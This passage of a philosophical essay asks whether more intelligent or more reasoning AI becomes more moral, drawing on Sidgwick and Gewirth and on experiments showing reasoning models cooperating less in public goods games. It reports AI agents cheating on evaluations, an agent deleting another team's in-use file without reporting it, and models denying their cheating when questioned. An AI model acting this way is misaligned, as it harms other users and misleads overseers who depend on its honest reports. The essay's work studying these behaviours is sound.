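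Kornai recognises that even a flawless argument would leave difficulties. The machine has to see that we are agents, and people have often failed to see this in animals and in one another. It might also understand the proof and ignore it, since contradicting oneself isn't very painful. The comparison with geometry fails here because nobody has ever squared the circle, but people violate one another's freedom every day, including people who could follow Gewirth's reasoning.

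Kornai suggests that more rational machines might restrain the less rational ones. To guarantee this, he would need a second theorem showing that no system of reasoning can get ahead of its rivals without also proving Gewirth's conclusion. He admits this part of his proposal is speculative. It is also hard to see why the theorem should be true, because a machine could presumably excel at logic and engineering while treating a proof about rights as a proof about what other agents would like.

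### Sidgwick's two principles

Sidgwick found a similar gap in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), where he tried to say what it is rational to do. Two principles seemed evident to him on reflection. One is that a person should aim at his own greatest good over his whole life. The other is that, from the point of view of the universe, one person's good matters no more than another's, so a rational person should aim at the good of everyone. These principles conflict whenever helping others requires a real sacrifice, and Sidgwick couldn't show that either was mistaken.

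Sidgwick saw that one might argue with an egoist who says that his own happiness is good absolutely, by asking why other people's happiness isn't equally good. But a more careful egoist says only that he has reason to pursue his own happiness, as everyone else has reason to pursue theirs, and Sidgwick had no proof that this egoist was irrational. A God who rewarded benevolence and punished selfishness would remove the conflict, and would in effect make the benefit premise true. But Sidgwick didn't think that ethics could establish that such a God exists.

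Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer try to resolve the conflict in *The Objectivity of Ethics and the Unity of Practical Reason* (2012). They argue that we should be suspicious of a conviction if evolution would have given it to us whether or not it was true. Creatures that looked after themselves and their relatives left more descendants, so evolution easily explains why egoism seems reasonable. It doesn't so easily explain why anyone believes that a distant stranger's good matters as much as their own. De Lazari-Radek and Singer think we reach this belief by reasoning, as we reach mathematical truths, and should therefore trust universal benevolence over egoism.

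Guy Kahane objects in *Evolution and Impartiality* (2014) that evolution also explains our conviction that suffering is bad. If the argument discredits egoism, it seems to discredit this conviction too, and universal benevolence gives little guidance without some idea of what is good or bad for people. If we can defend the conviction in some other way, perhaps an egoist can defend egoism in the same way.

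A superintelligence could ask the kind of questions about its training that we ask about our evolution. If its designers' rewards explain why its own good seems so important to it, that impression isn't much evidence that its own good really is so important. The same applies to its belief that strangers matter, if the rewards explain that too.

Suppose de Lazari-Radek and Singer are right, and the machine agrees with them. It then knows that it has most reason to spare the farmer. But we assumed that it always does what is best for itself. Like the machine that wrote excellent papers on ethics, it might find their article convincing and still take the farmer's field.

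### Language models in cooperation games

Several researchers have tested a more modest hope, that better reasoning makes an agent more cooperative. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) had language models play a public goods game. Each of four players has 100 points to keep or put into a common project, which doubles all contributions and divides the total equally among the four. A player who contributes 100 points therefore gets 50 back, and each of the others gains 50. If all four contribute, each ends up with 200 points, but any one player would have more by keeping their own points.

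OpenAI's GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered at once, but only 33 per cent of the time when Li and Shirado made it reason through fifteen steps first. Asking it to reconsider its first answer also made it much less cooperative. Li and Shirado then compared ordinary models with reasoning models from the same companies, using the public goods game and a prisoner's dilemma in which each of two players can give the other 100 points, which the game doubles.

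| Models (ordinary / reasoning) | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | Cooperation in the public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 95% / 16% | 96% / 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 96% / 3% | 100% / 2% |
| DeepSeek V3 / R1 | 3% / 0% | 23% / 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet / with extended thinking | 100% / 96% | 99% / 93% |

Reasoning models cooperated less in every pair, but by very different amounts. Claude hardly changed, and DeepSeek V3 seldom cooperated even without reasoning.

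In another experiment, groups of four played the public goods game for ten rounds. Thrasymachus could cite the mixed groups, where o1 earned more than GPT-4o because it kept its points while GPT-4o contributed. But Socrates could cite the unmixed groups, where groups of only o1 earned 740 points on average and groups of only GPT-4o earned 3,932.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) added rewards and punishments, which Fox and Shulman's first route depends on. Seven copies of a model played fifteen rounds. In each round, every copy received 20 tokens and chose between a group whose members could spend tokens to reward or punish one another and a group without that option. Members' contributions were multiplied by 1.6 and then shared among the group.

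Llama 3.3 70B, an ordinary model, contributed 18.7 tokens on average, about as many as people did in an earlier study that used a similar game. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4, and 69 per cent of its contributions were of 5 tokens or fewer, which Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues counted as free-riding. It joined the group with punishments only 28 per cent of the time. Its explanations included the claim that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff. Yet it earned about 40 tokens a round, roughly what players get if nobody contributes, while GPT-4o earned 48. Since o1-mini wasn't especially good at serving its own interests, it is a poor example of a machine that reliably secures its own good.

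Results for DeepSeek V3 also differ between the two studies. It rarely contributed in Li and Shirado's game, but Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that it contributed 14 of its 20 tokens on average and never free-rode. The rules and the wording of the instructions evidently have a large effect on the results.

### Models that cheat less

Companies have since replaced all these models with much more capable ones, and some recent results point the other way. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8 per cent of runs, and that the seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI or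 Anthropic. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent of runs, and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent.

Cheating isn't the same as selfishness, although we would expect some of the strongest models to be among the worst cheats if better reasoning made models greedy. In one case Faisal describes, an agent had to free space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and didn't report this. The agent wronged the other team, but it is hard to see what it gained. Points in the cooperation games are also an unclear measure of self-interest, because a model can't spend them. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately didn't tell the models what to aim for, so the results partly reflect how each model interpreted the task.

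Low rates in one set of tests don't mean that the problem has gone away, either. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in all of the institute's tests of what models can do. In its cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6 per cent of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 per cent. When testers questioned the models afterwards, they often failed to admit it, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. The cases where they did call it wrong look like counterexamples to moral intellectualism, though Socrates could again deny that the models knew it was wrong when they cheated.

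Training makes both kinds of evidence hard to interpret. GPT-4o and o1 differ in how OpenAI trained them as well as in how long they reason. Li and Shirado suggest that human feedback during training may teach models to give cooperative answers, whereas the techniques behind reasoning models come partly from programs built to beat people at poker, where one player's gain is another's loss. A simpler possible explanation is that reasoning models get a lot of practice on problems with a single correct answer, and in textbook game theory the correct answer is to keep the points.

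The experiment in which GPT-4o reasoned through extra steps is better evidence, because the model and its training stayed the same. But GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one trial the last step included ensuring its own self-interest. It may have been imitating its training texts, in which people who analyse such games step by step usually conclude that one shouldn't contribute. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also ran the reasoning model o3-mini at three levels of effort, and its average contribution rose from 9.3 tokens to 11.1 and then 12.6. They ran the highest level only once, and nearly 30 per cent of the contributions in that run counted as free-riding. This isn't strong evidence that reasoning makes models generous, but it counts against the claim that more reasoning always makes them less so.

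The low cheating rates may reflect deliberate training rather than intelligence. Myers and Everett thought the same of models' agreement with human moral intuitions. Training can also make models behave worse. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) mentions research by Anthropic in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously in other ways. To find out whether intelligence itself makes a model more just, researchers would need to make it more capable without changing what its training rewards. Even then, a model that cared about the other team's files could get the same score as one that had only learned that testers check for missing files.
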